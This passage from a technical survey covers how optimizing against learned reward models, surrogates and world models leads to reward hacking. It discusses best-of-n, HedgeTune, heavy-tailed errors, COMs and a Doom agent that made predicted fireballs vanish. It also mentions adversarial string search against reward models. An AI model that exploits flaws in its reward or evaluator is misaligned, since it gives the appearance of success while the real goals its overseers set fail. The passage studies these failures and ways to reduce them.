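Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four patterns by the slope of r at the two ends. If true reward rises with rank at both ends, drawing more samples keeps improving the true reward of the chosen answer. If it falls at both ends, more samples lower that reward from the start. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, the chosen answer's true reward goes up and then down as samples are added. If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, the chosen answer's true reward first falls and later recovers, which they call "reward grokking".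 The slope at the bottom is only a rough guide, because best-of-n rarely picks an answer from there. In the toy example, that slope is zero, yet the chosen answer's true reward still rises at first.

Their further claim that F has at most one peak or trough for any bounded true reward is too strong. Suppose that answers are worth 1 if their rank is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and 0 otherwise. The average rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, drops to about 0.05 near n = 45 and climbs back to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The formula for F′ does imply that F has at most one turning point if r has at most one, as in the toy example.

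### Softening the choice and tuning n

Soft best-of-n draws n answers and then picks among them at random, with probabilities that favour high scores:

P(answer i) = exp(λ r̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λ r̂ⱼ)

A softer version of best-of-n picks one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). Setting λ to 0 ignores the scores, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. If there are two answers, scoring 0.9 and 0.6, λ = 5 picks the higher one 82% of the time. An overrated answer is no longer certain to be picked, but the user has to choose λ as well as n.

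Best-of-Poisson, introduced by Khalaf and colleagues, has only one parameter, μ. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. This approximates the policy with the highest average proxy score for a given KL divergence, which is hard to sample from directly because doing so requires a sum over every possible answer. When scores are uniformly distributed, best-of-Poisson's divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that policy's at the same average proxy score. Best-of-Poisson therefore raises the proxy score efficiently, but the true reward can still rise and then fall.

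Their remedy, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which true reward stops rising. It starts from a set of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score, and replaces each proxy score by its rank u. For a trial value of n, it estimates the integral

∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + n ln u) u^(n−1) du

which is the slope F′(n) in another form. It then adjusts n until the integral is zero and rounds to a whole number. In the toy example, the integral is zero at n = √156, or about 12.5. For soft best-of-n, the method looks for the λ at which the covariance between proxy rank and true reward among the selected answers is zero. At that point, favouring higher scores a little more would no longer bring better answers.

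HedgeTune needs true scores, perhaps from a stronger model that costs too much to run on every answer. Khalaf and colleagues regard collecting these scores as a one-time calibration. HedgeTune also assumes that the slope is zero at only one point. In the example with two good ranges of rank, the slope is zero near n = 3 and again near n = 45, and the second of these is the worst choice of n.

The first test of the method used 60,000 machine-written summaries of one Reddit post. A reward model's score served as the true reward, and reversing the order of the best summaries gave a faulty proxy. HedgeTune found the peak in true reward for best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. With only the top 5% reversed, a well-chosen λ made soft best-of-n about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards.

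A more realistic test used small proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons that a larger reward model had labelled. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. True reward rose and then fell in some runs, especially when the proxy had little data or a quarter of its labels were wrong. With other proxies, true reward fell from the start, so n = 1 was best, and a few showed the late recovery. Where true reward peaked, soft best-of-n reached about the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed nearly flat, so its advantage here was that a large n did less damage.

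### What a generator's coverage allows

The reward model limits what any selection method can achieve, even one that is tuned perfectly. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate this limit from two quantities. One is ε², the reward model's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary answers. The other is coverage, which compares a good policy π* with the generator π₀:

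C = average, over y drawn from π*, of π*(y)/π₀(y)

If π* always gives the one correct answer and the generator gives that answer 1% of the time, C is 100. A low C means the generator often produces good answers by itself.

They prove that for any selection method and any C of at least 16, there is a case in which the method falls short of π* by at least

¼ √(C ε²)

With C = 100 and ε² = 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.25. A model can have an average squared error of 0.01 if it is exact on 99% of answers and off by 1 on the rest. If the correct answer makes up that 1%, the model may score it no higher than a wrong one, and drawing more samples cannot reveal the mistake.

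By the density-ratio bound for best-of-n, the root-mean-square error on the winner is at most √(n ε²), which here is 1 for n = 100. A smaller n lowers this bound, but the draws may then contain no good answer. Huang and colleagues show that with a suitable n, best-of-n does about as well as any method can if the largest value of π*(y)/π₀(y) is limited. If only the average C is limited, it can fall short of other methods. Best-of-n also provably gets worse once n passes a critical point.

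One proposed algorithm limits how far selection can move from the generator, as measured by the chi-squared divergence. This divergence averages the ratio of an answer's probability after selection to its probability under the generator, minus 1, while the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. An answer that selection makes a million times likelier counts as a million in the first average and about 14 in the second. The algorithm enforces the limit by rejecting some sampled answers, and its performance guarantee does not weaken as the number of samples, n, grows. In tests on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-n but did not fall under the new algorithm.

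These guarantees cover the worst case, and real reward models may be better than that. Sriraman and Block (2026) reexamine the question under different assumptions in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Block also co-wrote a 2026 paper that describes the chi-squared method as too conservative in practice because it penalizes all unusual answers equally. The paper reports that the method had trouble beating best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

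### Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) introduces a method called caution, which lowers an answer's score more the less familiar the answer looks. The method adapts an idea from reinforcement learning, where researchers have rewarded agents for reaching situations that a neural network predicts badly, because bad predictions are a sign of novelty. Caution instead takes bad predictions as a reason to distrust an answer's score.

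The method needs a second, small network, the predictor. For each answer, the reward model computes a long list of numbers in one of its middle layers, and the predictor learns to reproduce that list. It trains only on answers that the generator typically gives, and needs no labels. On familiar answers its error should be small, and on strange ones large. The adjusted score is

r̂(x, y) − λ ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

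where T is the list from the reward model and P is the predictor's attempt at it. Best-of-n then selects the answer with the highest adjusted score.

Yu and colleagues tested this with a language model of 3 billion parameters and up to 512 answers per question. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K questions, then applied it to harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard) as well. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n, followed by the percentage at n = 512.

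| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution raised peak accuracy by 3.3 points and accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 points. The paper describes accuracy as improving steadily with n, but its figures show a small drop from the peak.

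On the two harder sets, the penalty alone did best, even though it selects the most typical answer and does not measure whether that answer is right. The reward model must therefore have made the choice worse on these questions, and on BigBench-Hard it led to almost no correct answers at n = 512. Subtracting a penalty from such a score reduces the damage, but the score still affects which answer is chosen.

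Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. The wrong answer did not use the required format for the final result and the correct one did, so the penalty could separate them without detecting the mathematical error.

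Making the predictor too good can worsen selection. A larger predictor reproduced the reward model's numbers with about half the error of a small one but selected slightly worse answers, probably because it also predicted unfamiliar answers well. The choice of target matters more. When the predictor learned the output of a network with random weights, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, while the best setting in the same comparison reached 81.0%. Familiarity seems to help only when it concerns the features that the reward model uses.

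### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether a limit on KL divergence protects against a model's enormous errors can depend on how often the model makes them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Power laws have heavy tails, and the normal distribution has a light one.

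For any heavy-tailed error, they prove, a policy can make the average error as large as it likes while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays as close to zero as it likes. Suppose that X exceeds t with probability 1/t³. An error above a million then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that produces such an error once in 10,000 answers raises the average proxy reward by about 150. Its KL divergence is only about

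10⁻⁴ × ln(10⁻⁴/10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 0.003 nats

The policy's other answers are all unchanged, so its average true reward hardly moves. With a KL divergence penalty of any ordinary size, this policy looks excellent. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

When the learned score's errors are light-tailed, a small KL budget limits how much a policy can exploit them. If the error is normal with standard deviation 1, a policy within d nats of the original can raise the average error by at most √(2d), which is about 0.08 for 0.003 nats. As the budget shrinks, this limit falls to zero, but the possible gain in true reward shrinks too.

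Another of their results, closer to best-of-n, concerns the average true reward of answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as the threshold rises. If X is independent of V and has a heavy tail (in a slightly stricter sense), and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, this average returns to that of a random answer. This happens because an extreme score then nearly always comes from an enormous error on an ordinary answer. If X is independent of V and its tail falls as fast as a normal distribution's, and V has no upper limit, the average instead grows without limit.

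Heavy-tailed errors of this kind make strong selection no better than no selection, but also no worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. A small KL divergence doesn't prevent it, since best-of-1,000 sampling stays within 6 nats of the original distribution however large the errors in the selected samples' scores are.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which kind of tail real reward models have. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were also roughly normal for the smaller model, but their distribution was ambiguous for the larger. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method normally used to attack language models. The best string scored 2.24, compared with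 an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the language model, while its average reward would be only 0.02 higher.

This evidence favours light tails, but the tests measured the whole score U rather than the error X, and no search could cover every string. The independence condition probably fails too. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think it probably fell because the error depends on true quality, but they also consider it possible that Gao and colleagues' reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

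Developers can clip a score to give it an upper limit, which rules out unlimited errors. But clipping may distort the goal when real outcomes have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses if its reward were clipped.

### Choosing a robot's next movement

Best-of-n can also choose physical actions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu et al., 2026) tested it on a simulated robot arm. The arm's controller is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each decision, the controller proposes between 1 and 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier predicts the result of each sequence over five control steps and scores that result, weighting safety and task progress equally. The robot follows the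 best-scoring sequence for five steps, and the process repeats.

Khattar and colleagues used a physics simulator with added errors as the verifier, so their study does not measure how accurate learned verifiers are. One error added noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted object positions, and the other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They then rescored the chosen movements with an accurate copy of the simulator.

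The experiment ran 60 cases ten times for each setting. With the faulty verifiers, averaged over the three errors, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of runs that completed the task safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate verifier, the figures at 75 candidates were 49.8% and 4.5%. The faulty verifiers therefore gave about half of the accurate verifier's gain in safe completion but only a fifth of its reduction in violations.

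Some groups of tasks did much worse. On the hardest tasks involving people, with an arm that responded too strongly in the verifier, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Runs with more repetitions showed a similar change. When the task was to hand over a soda can, with noisy positions, completion fell from five runs in ten at n = 5 to one in ten at n = 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, so they don't show how common such declines are. In the tasks involving people, the predicted reward fell along with safe completion between n = 30 and n = 75. Predicted and accurate reward diverged most clearly in a task with a frying pan, where the predicted reward of the chosen movements rose from 0.12 to 0.20 while their accurate reward fell from just above zero to just below it.

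Rejecting every movement predicted to be unsafe would not solve the problem. When Khattar and colleagues did this on saved decisions with noisy positions, the number of chosen movements that looked safe but broke a safety rule rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Some of this increase may have occurred because the count with 5 candidates left out 268 decisions at which nothing looked safe, and these may have been the most dangerous moments. But missed violations also rose when the simulated arm responded wrongly, from 17 to 50 for the weak arm and from 16 to 42 for the strong one.

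Changing the weights on safety and progress helped on the tasks involving people but made both measures worse across the cases with the weak arm. For noisy positions, the best-fitting weight on safety was zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

Soft best-of-n did somewhat better. With 75 candidates and the best setting of those tried, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for the weak arm and from 47.8% to 52.2% for the strong arm. It also lowered violations by 2 to 3 points. For noisy positions, safe completion rose by only 1.3 points. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so chance could easily produce a difference of 3 points, and picking the best setting afterwards makes the gains look larger than they are. The best setting also differed between the three errors, and a very soft choice lost most of the verifier's benefit.

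## Designing molecules and machines against a surrogate

Best-of-n can only choose among candidates that a generator already produces. Designers often want something better than anyone has made, such as a DNA sequence that binds more strongly to a protein or a robot body that runs faster. They have a table of past designs with measured values, but each new measurement may require synthesizing a molecule or building a robot. Offline model-based optimization tries to find a better design using only the table. It trains a model, called the surrogate, to predict the measurement, then searches for the design with the highest predicted value.

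*Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares this task to active learning with zero rounds of experiments. In active learning, researchers measure the designs with the best predicted scores, add the results to the training data and refit the model. An overrated design uses up one experiment, but its result improves the model, so testing designs with uncertain predictions can be worthwhile. Without further experiments, the error stays in the model, and choosing a design with an uncertain prediction only adds risk.

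### Climbing from the best known designs

Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Bench*, assembled eight tasks of this kind and ran ten methods on them. The simplest method fits a neural network f̂ to the table and then changes the design x in small steps that raise its score:

x ← x + s ∇ₓ f̂(x)

Gradient ascent starts from the 128 best designs in the table and takes 200 steps from each, which gives 128 proposals. An attacker follows the same kind of gradient to fool an image classifier, but the designer hopes the true value will rise with the surrogate's score.

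That hope fails in the Ant task, where a design is a list of 60 numbers that give the size, angle and position of a four-legged robot's limbs, and a simulator measures how well the robot runs. The best robot in the table earns a reward of about 165. After the climb, the best of the 128 new robots earned −100, averaged over eight runs.

When a robot's design is a list of 60 numbers, most possible designs are bad. Trabucco and colleagues drew 3,200 random designs for several tasks, and these generally scored below the best designs in the data. Good designs fill only a thin region of the space, and performance can drop steeply at its edges, as it did when they changed only the angle of one front leg on another robot, D'Kitty.

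The robots in the table are mostly variations on a working body, so the data contain little information about directions that lead out of the thin region. The surrogate still has a slope in those directions, but the squared error on the table hardly constrains that slope, and the climb follows it wherever it points upwards. The same thing happened with the junk features of the linear model.

The damage also depends on how many steps the optimizer takes. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, tracked the designs' true value after each step. With an ordinary surrogate, the optimizer could reach good designs, but their true value soon fell as it continued, much as the gold reward did in language models. Stopping at the right step would have prevented the loss, but a designer without access to the true function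 can't tell which step that is. *Design-Bench* fixed the number of steps at 200 and left a better rule to future work.

Some of the naive method's bad reputation comes from poor implementation. Trabucco and colleagues rescaled every input and output to a standard deviation of 1 and adjusted the step size to the number of dimensions. With these changes, the naive method was competitive with more complex methods on four of the eight tasks. Without the rescaling, its result on one robot task was 1.4 times worse.

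### A better design has to differ from the data

A table of mediocre designs can contain the parts of an excellent one. Suppose a robot's speed is the sum of contributions from its legs and its body. In one robot in the table, the legs contribute 5 and the body 1. In another, the legs contribute 1 and the body 5. Each has a speed of 6, but a robot with the better legs and the better body would reach 10. A surrogate that has learned to add the two contributions can find this robot, although nobody has built one like it. But if the better legs are too heavy for the better body, the robot will fall over, and the surrogate will still recommend it because it only adds the two contributions.

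Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a designer knows only that the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance. At a distance r from a design worth y, the true value could be as low as y − Lr. This guaranteed value falls with distance from the designs in the table, so the design with the best guarantee is always the best one already in the table. Any method that proposes a new design therefore assumes that the function has more structure than this.

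Trabucco and colleagues point out that the best designs usually lie in the tail of the data, so a search that stays very close to typical examples may never find them. But the surrogate was trained on few examples from the tail. For example, Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, use a surrogate to predict a score that is higher for oily molecules that are easy to make and have few rings. Its root-mean-square error is 4.6 over the whole dataset, but 25.5 for the 2.7% of molecules with two or more rings.

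By these figures, the 2.7% account for about 83% of the total squared error. Without them, the typical error would be about 1.9. The top candidate from a search on this surrogate was a molecule with two rings, even though rings lower the true score.

### Lowering the scores that a climb would reach

Conservative objective models (COMs), the method that Trabucco and colleagues propose, train the surrogate with its later use in mind. The procedure is:

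1. Draw a design x₀ from the table and climb the current surrogate from it for 50 steps, to a design x_T.
2. Adjust the surrogate's weights to fit the measured values, while also pushing the score of x_T down and the score of x₀ up.
3. Repeat, so that new climbs find whatever the surrogate now overrates.
4. After training, start from the best design in the table, climb for 50 steps and propose the result.

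The final climb is no longer than the ones used in training, so it stays in a region where training has already lowered the scores.

If D is the distribution of designs in the table and μ is the distribution of designs at the ends of the climbs, step 2 minimizes

α [average of f̂ over μ − average of f̂ over D] + ½ × average over D of (f̂(x) − y)²

where α sets the strength of the correction. The push upwards on real designs is there to stop the surrogate from underrating everything.

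A simplified calculation shows what this does. Suppose that μ stays fixed and that the surrogate can take any value at any design. Setting the derivative at each x to zero gives

f̂(x) = y − α [μ(x)/D(x) − 1]

μ(x)/D(x) is the density ratio that limited the error of a search in the linear case. With α = 0.5, a design that is three times as common after the climbs as in the table scores 1 point below its measured value, and a design that no climb reaches scores 0.5 points above its measured value. If a design never occurs in the table, the ratio is infinite and the loss sets no lower limit on the score. In practice, the network's smoothness limits how far the score falls, and once it has dropped, new climbs tend to end elsewhere.

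COMs therefore trade some accuracy on ordinary designs for a safer search, as the heavily penalized linear model did. They resemble adversarial training, except that nobody knows the true value of x_T. Training lowers the score of x_T whether or not the surrogate had overrated it, so the search can also miss a design that is better.

If α is too large, the search can't leave the table at all. A suitable α also depends on the scale of the measured values, so Trabucco and colleagues set a limit τ instead and let α adjust during training:

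average of f̂ over μ − average of f̂ over D ≤ τ

They used τ = 0.5 for all tasks with continuous designs and τ = 2.0 for all tasks with discrete ones. Since they had scaled the measured values to a standard deviation of 1, τ = 0.5 means that a climb may raise the predicted value by half a standard deviation on average. They do not explain why larger values of τ, which should give less protection, made the results more stable in the two tasks where they varied it.

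### What the lower bound assumes

Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, COMs do not overrate the designs at the ends of the climbs on average:

average of f̂(x_T) ≤ average of f(x_T)

The proof requires a limit on how fast the true function can change from one design to the next, and a sufficiently larger limit for the surrogate. It also requires α to be large enough and the network to be wide enough to be in the "lazy" regime described earlier. The proof adds random noise to the data and to the climbed designs.

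The first condition may hold only with a very large constant in the tasks that matter. D'Kitty's performance changes sharply with one angle, and *Design-Bench* notes that changing a single atom can greatly alter a drug molecule. The condition on α may also fail, because the algorithm as they ran it chooses α to satisfy the limit τ, and nothing ensures that this value is large enough for the theorem.

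The bound covers an average over climbs, so some designs may still have scores that are too high. If the designer then picks the one with the highest score, the optimizer's curse applies again. For the final design, the guarantee includes an extra term that grows with its distance from the designs found in training. A lower bound is also informative only if it is reasonably high, since a surrogate that gave every new design a terrible score would also provide a lower bound.

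### When caution helps and when it costs

The table compares the simple climb with COMs on five tasks. Design-Bench scales the scores so that 0 is the worst design and 1 the best in a larger dataset. The surrogate usually trains on only the weaker designs in that dataset. Each method proposes 128 designs, and each cell gives the true score of the best one, followed by the median. The medians for Hopper come from Trabucco and colleagues' paper on COMs.

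| Task | Best in the table | Simple climb | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (robot body) | 0.565 | 0.293, 0.134 | 0.944, 0.519 |
| D'Kitty (robot body) | 0.884 | 0.874, 0.509 | 0.949, 0.885 |
| Hopper (robot controller) | 1.0 | 1.035, 0.092 | 2.056, 0.375 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518, 0.476 | 0.439, 0.386 |
| TF Bind 8 (DNA sequence) | 0.439 | 0.977, 0.609 | 0.973, 0.497 |

COMs clearly outperform the other methods on the three robot tasks. Hopper is the hardest of these for a surrogate, because each design consists of the 5,126 weights of a neural network that controls a hopping robot, and the table has only 3,200 examples. The best COMs proposal scores twice as high as the best known controller, but the median proposal scores much lower than that controller, so anyone who uses the method this way needs to be able to test many proposals.

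On the other two tasks, the simple climb does at least as well. In TF Bind 8, the goal is to find a string of eight DNA letters that binds strongly to a certain protein. The table contains half of all such strings, so the climb can't go far from the data. (The COMs paper gives 0.945 for its own method here, instead of 0.973.) In TF Bind 10, the strings have ten letters and the table covers only about 5% of them. The best proposal from the simple climb scores 0.657 and the median proposal 0.474, barely above the 0.467 of the best sequence in the table.

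The high scores on TF Bind 8 are also less impressive than they look. The table contains the weaker half of all sequences, so any sequence outside it beats the best one inside. The best of 128 random sequences would on average rank in the top 1%. The medians are more informative. Random sequences would have a median of about 0.44, so the simple climb's 0.609 is much better than chance, while COMs' 0.497 is only slightly better.

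A simpler way to be cautious is to average the scores of several surrogates or use the lowest one. Trabucco and colleagues trained five networks and searched for designs that maximized the lowest of their predictions. This raised the best score on Ant from 0.293 to 0.479, still below the best robot in the table. The five networks learn from the same examples, so they can all be wrong in the same direction where examples are missing.

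No method does best on every task. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that uses no gradients, averaged 1.214 on Ant with an ordinary surrogate, higher than COMs scored. But its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.732, and its median proposal scored −0.045. On a neural network design task, COMs scored 0.459, while Bayesian optimization, which chooses designs by their expected improvement under a probabilistic model, scored 1.079.

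### A learned critic of realism

Yao and colleagues leave the surrogate alone and restrict the search instead. They train a second network, the critic c, to give high scores to designs from the table and low scores to designs that the search proposes. A limit on how fast c can change from one design to the next prevents it from exaggerating small differences. The search then solves

maximize f̂(z) subject to c(z) ≥ average of c over the table

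so a proposal must look at least as realistic to the critic as the average real design. For molecules and DNA, z is a list of numbers that another network can decode into a sequence.

The constraint is hard to enforce directly, so they turn it into a penalty:

f̂(z) − λ [average of c over the table − c(z)]

With λ = 0, this is an ordinary search on the surrogate, while a very large λ makes it optimize only for realism. The algorithm tries 200 values of λ between these extremes. For each one, it looks among random designs for a point where the slopes of the two terms nearly cancel, which is roughly where a search with that λ would end. It then uses the λ with the lowest penalized score at its point. The algorithm retrains the critic after every few rounds of search and keeps updating λ. No fixed λ worked best on all eight tasks.

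Unlike COMs, the critic uses no measured values, so it penalizes an unusual design even if the surrogate scores it correctly, much like the penalty for unfamiliar answers in best-of-n. COMs lower the scores only of designs that a climb reaches, but they require retraining the surrogate, which isn't always possible.

Yao and colleagues compared the methods with one proposal and with 128. A single proposal is the more realistic test when each experiment is expensive or dangerous. Each cell below gives the true score for one proposal, followed by the best true score among 128. The last column combines the critic with Bayesian optimization.

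| Task | Best in the table | Simple climb | COMs | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.429, 0.977 | 0.439, 0.902 | 0.570, 0.954 |
| D'Kitty | 0.88 | 0.57, 0.87 | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.71, 0.72 |
| Oily molecules | 11.3 | −5.4, −5.1 | 30.8, 42.0 | 21.3, 122.1 |
| Branin (a formula in two variables) | −13.0 | −245, −115 | −3,099, −1,981 | −2.6, −0.5 |

The simple climb no longer succeeds on TF Bind 8 when it is limited to one proposal. Its top choice scores 0.429 on average, so in at least some runs that choice came from the weaker half of all sequences. COMs scored exactly 0.439 in every run, which suggests that they proposed the best sequence already in the table or another with the same score.

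COMs fail badly on Branin, with an average score of −3,099. The task allows only designs within a certain rectangle, where the function never falls below about −308, so the climb must have left the rectangle. Lowering scores near the data evidently did not prevent this, at least in the version that Yao and colleagues ran.

Over all eight tasks, the critic with Bayesian optimization had the best average rank, 3.8 with one proposal, ahead of COMs at 5.5. With 128 proposals it again ranked first, at 3.0, and COMs fell to 8.5. The critic's weakness on D'Kitty seems to come from the Bayesian optimization. When the critic was combined with a simple climb instead, a single proposal scored 0.89, compared with 0.57 for the climb alone.

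How much it helps to restrict the search to realistic designs depends on the number of experiments available. For the oily molecules, Bayesian optimization without a critic averaged −52.5 with one proposal and 135.3 with 128. With the critic, the averages were 21.3 and 122.1. The restriction therefore helps a lot when a designer has only one attempt, but a designer with 128 attempts can tolerate many failures and may do better without it. The single-proposal results vary widely between runs, however, with standard deviations of 89 without the critic and 33 with it.

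A simple search may also be enough when designs can't move far from the data. In another of the eight tasks, the only design choice is a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin. The simple climb scored 0.86 with one proposal, and the critic with Bayesian optimization scored 0.60.

### When the judge is also a learned model

For many of these tasks, nobody makes the proposed designs. In the Superconductor task, a design lists how many atoms of each of 86 elements a material contains, and the goal is a high critical temperature, the temperature below which the material loses its electrical resistance. The best material in the table has a critical temperature of about 74 kelvin. A random forest, which is another learned model, predicts about 96 kelvin for the best proposal from the simple climb and 81 for the best from COMs.

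The forest ranks held-out materials well, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but those are real materials of the same kind as its training data. The simple climb could propose an impossible material, such as one with a negative number of atoms, and the forest would still predict a temperature for it. The forest also learned from the surrogate's training data, plus the better materials that the surrogate did not see. A proposal that exploits a misleading pattern in the shared data could score well on both models without being a good material, so the simple climb's lead over COMs on this task is weak evidence that it finds better materials.

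A learned model used to score designs can also give different methods nearly identical scores. Trabucco and colleagues tried a task in which the goal is to design a brighter fluorescent protein and a language-model-style network predicts the brightness. Eight of the ten methods scored 0.864 or 0.865, and the researchers left the task out of the benchmark.

This problem affects much of the field. Kim and colleagues list 20 benchmark tasks in biology, chemistry and materials science. A learned model scores the proposals in 12 of them, a simulation in three and a formula in another three. The other two, the TF Bind tasks, use a table of measured values for every possible design. These two are the closest to a laboratory test but unusually easy to cover with data, so success on them is weak evidence of success on proteins with hundreds of amino acids.

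Kim and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches when some experiments are possible. A laboratory would first measure designs that look promising or uncertain, to correct the surrogate where the search is likely to go. Once the experimental budget runs out, it would use a cautious offline method to make the final choice.

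## Planning inside a learned world model

A surrogate scores a finished design, but an agent that acts over time needs a model that predicts what each action leads to. Such a world model takes the current state and an action and gives a probability for each possible next state. The agent can feed each prediction back in as the new state to simulate a long sequence of actions and add up the rewards, without taking any of those actions.

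Some agents train a policy entirely on experience simulated by the world model, then use that policy in the real world. Others compare simulated futures before every action. Both kinds of agent optimize against the world model, because they search for whatever earns the most simulated reward.

Suppose the shortest real route through a maze takes 20 steps. The training data contain no attempt to walk through one particular wall, and the model wrongly predicts that the agent can pass. This error makes a 6-step route through the wall seem possible, so the planner prefers it. The imagined agent reaches the goal and collects its reward, so the error appears only when the real agent walks into the wall.

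Errors also build up over a long plan. If each prediction independently has a 99% chance of being right, a 3-step plan has a 97% chance of having no wrong predictions, while a 100-step plan has only a 37% chance.

### Fireballs that disappeared

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned model of a level from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the agent can only step aside. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the level.

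*World Models* used 10,000 episodes of random play to train two networks. One learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and the other learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary search then adjusted the 1,088 weights of a simple policy to survive as long as possible in the predicted game.

In early runs, the agent learned to move in a way that stopped the predicted monsters from firing at all in some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish, which is impossible in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says that an agent in this position "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network." Such tricks were easier to find because the policy could also read the world model's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing inside the game engine.

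To remedy this, they made the model more random. The model samples each next frame from a probability distribution it predicts, and a setting called the temperature controls how much the samples vary. They trained policies at five temperatures and tested each policy in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
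| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The policies with nearly perfect scores in the model did worse in the real game than a random policy, which scores 210. Exploitation explains only part of the gap. At a temperature of 0.10, the model always stays with its most likely prediction, so the predicted monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. The agent therefore has nothing to dodge and cannot learn to dodge.

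At a temperature of 1.15, the policy did better in the real game than in the model. A trick that relies on one exact response from the model probably fails when the responses vary, while dodging still works. Too much randomness makes the predicted game too hard to learn from, and the real score fell again at 1.30. Scores varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 556 at the best temperature.

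The scores in the model fall steadily as the temperature rises, so identifying 1.15 as the best choice required tests in the real game.

### When a model reverses a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a world model can be wrong and still safe to search. The paper treats worlds with finitely many states and actions. The value of a policy π in a world or model T is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

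J_T(π) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that matter. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

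If T is the real world and T′ is the learned model, switching from policy π to π′ looks like an improvement in T′ but makes performance worse in T.

The main theorem shows that a reversed pair exists whenever the set contains some policy together with all slight variations of its action probabilities, except in two cases. In the first, all policies in the set have the same value in the world or in the model, so there is nothing to rank. In the second, the policies have the same ranking in the world and in the model.

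The proof compares the gradients of a policy's real value and predicted value with respect to its action probabilities. If the gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other, which gives a reversed pair. A model could avoid reversed pairs only if the gradients pointed in the same direction throughout the region. But a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement in a small region extends to all policies. The real and predicted values would then rank all policies identically, a case the theorem excludes.

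Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't rule out reversals, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies of each kind. But if every nearly optimal policy has a real value within 0.1 of the best, a reversal among them can lower the real value by at most 0.1.

An optimizer won't necessarily end up at a reversed pair just because one exists. If the model's gradient and the real gradient differ by 10 degrees, there are reversed pairs nearby, but a small step along the model's gradient still raises the real value at 98% of the fastest possible rate.

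### Small sets of policies

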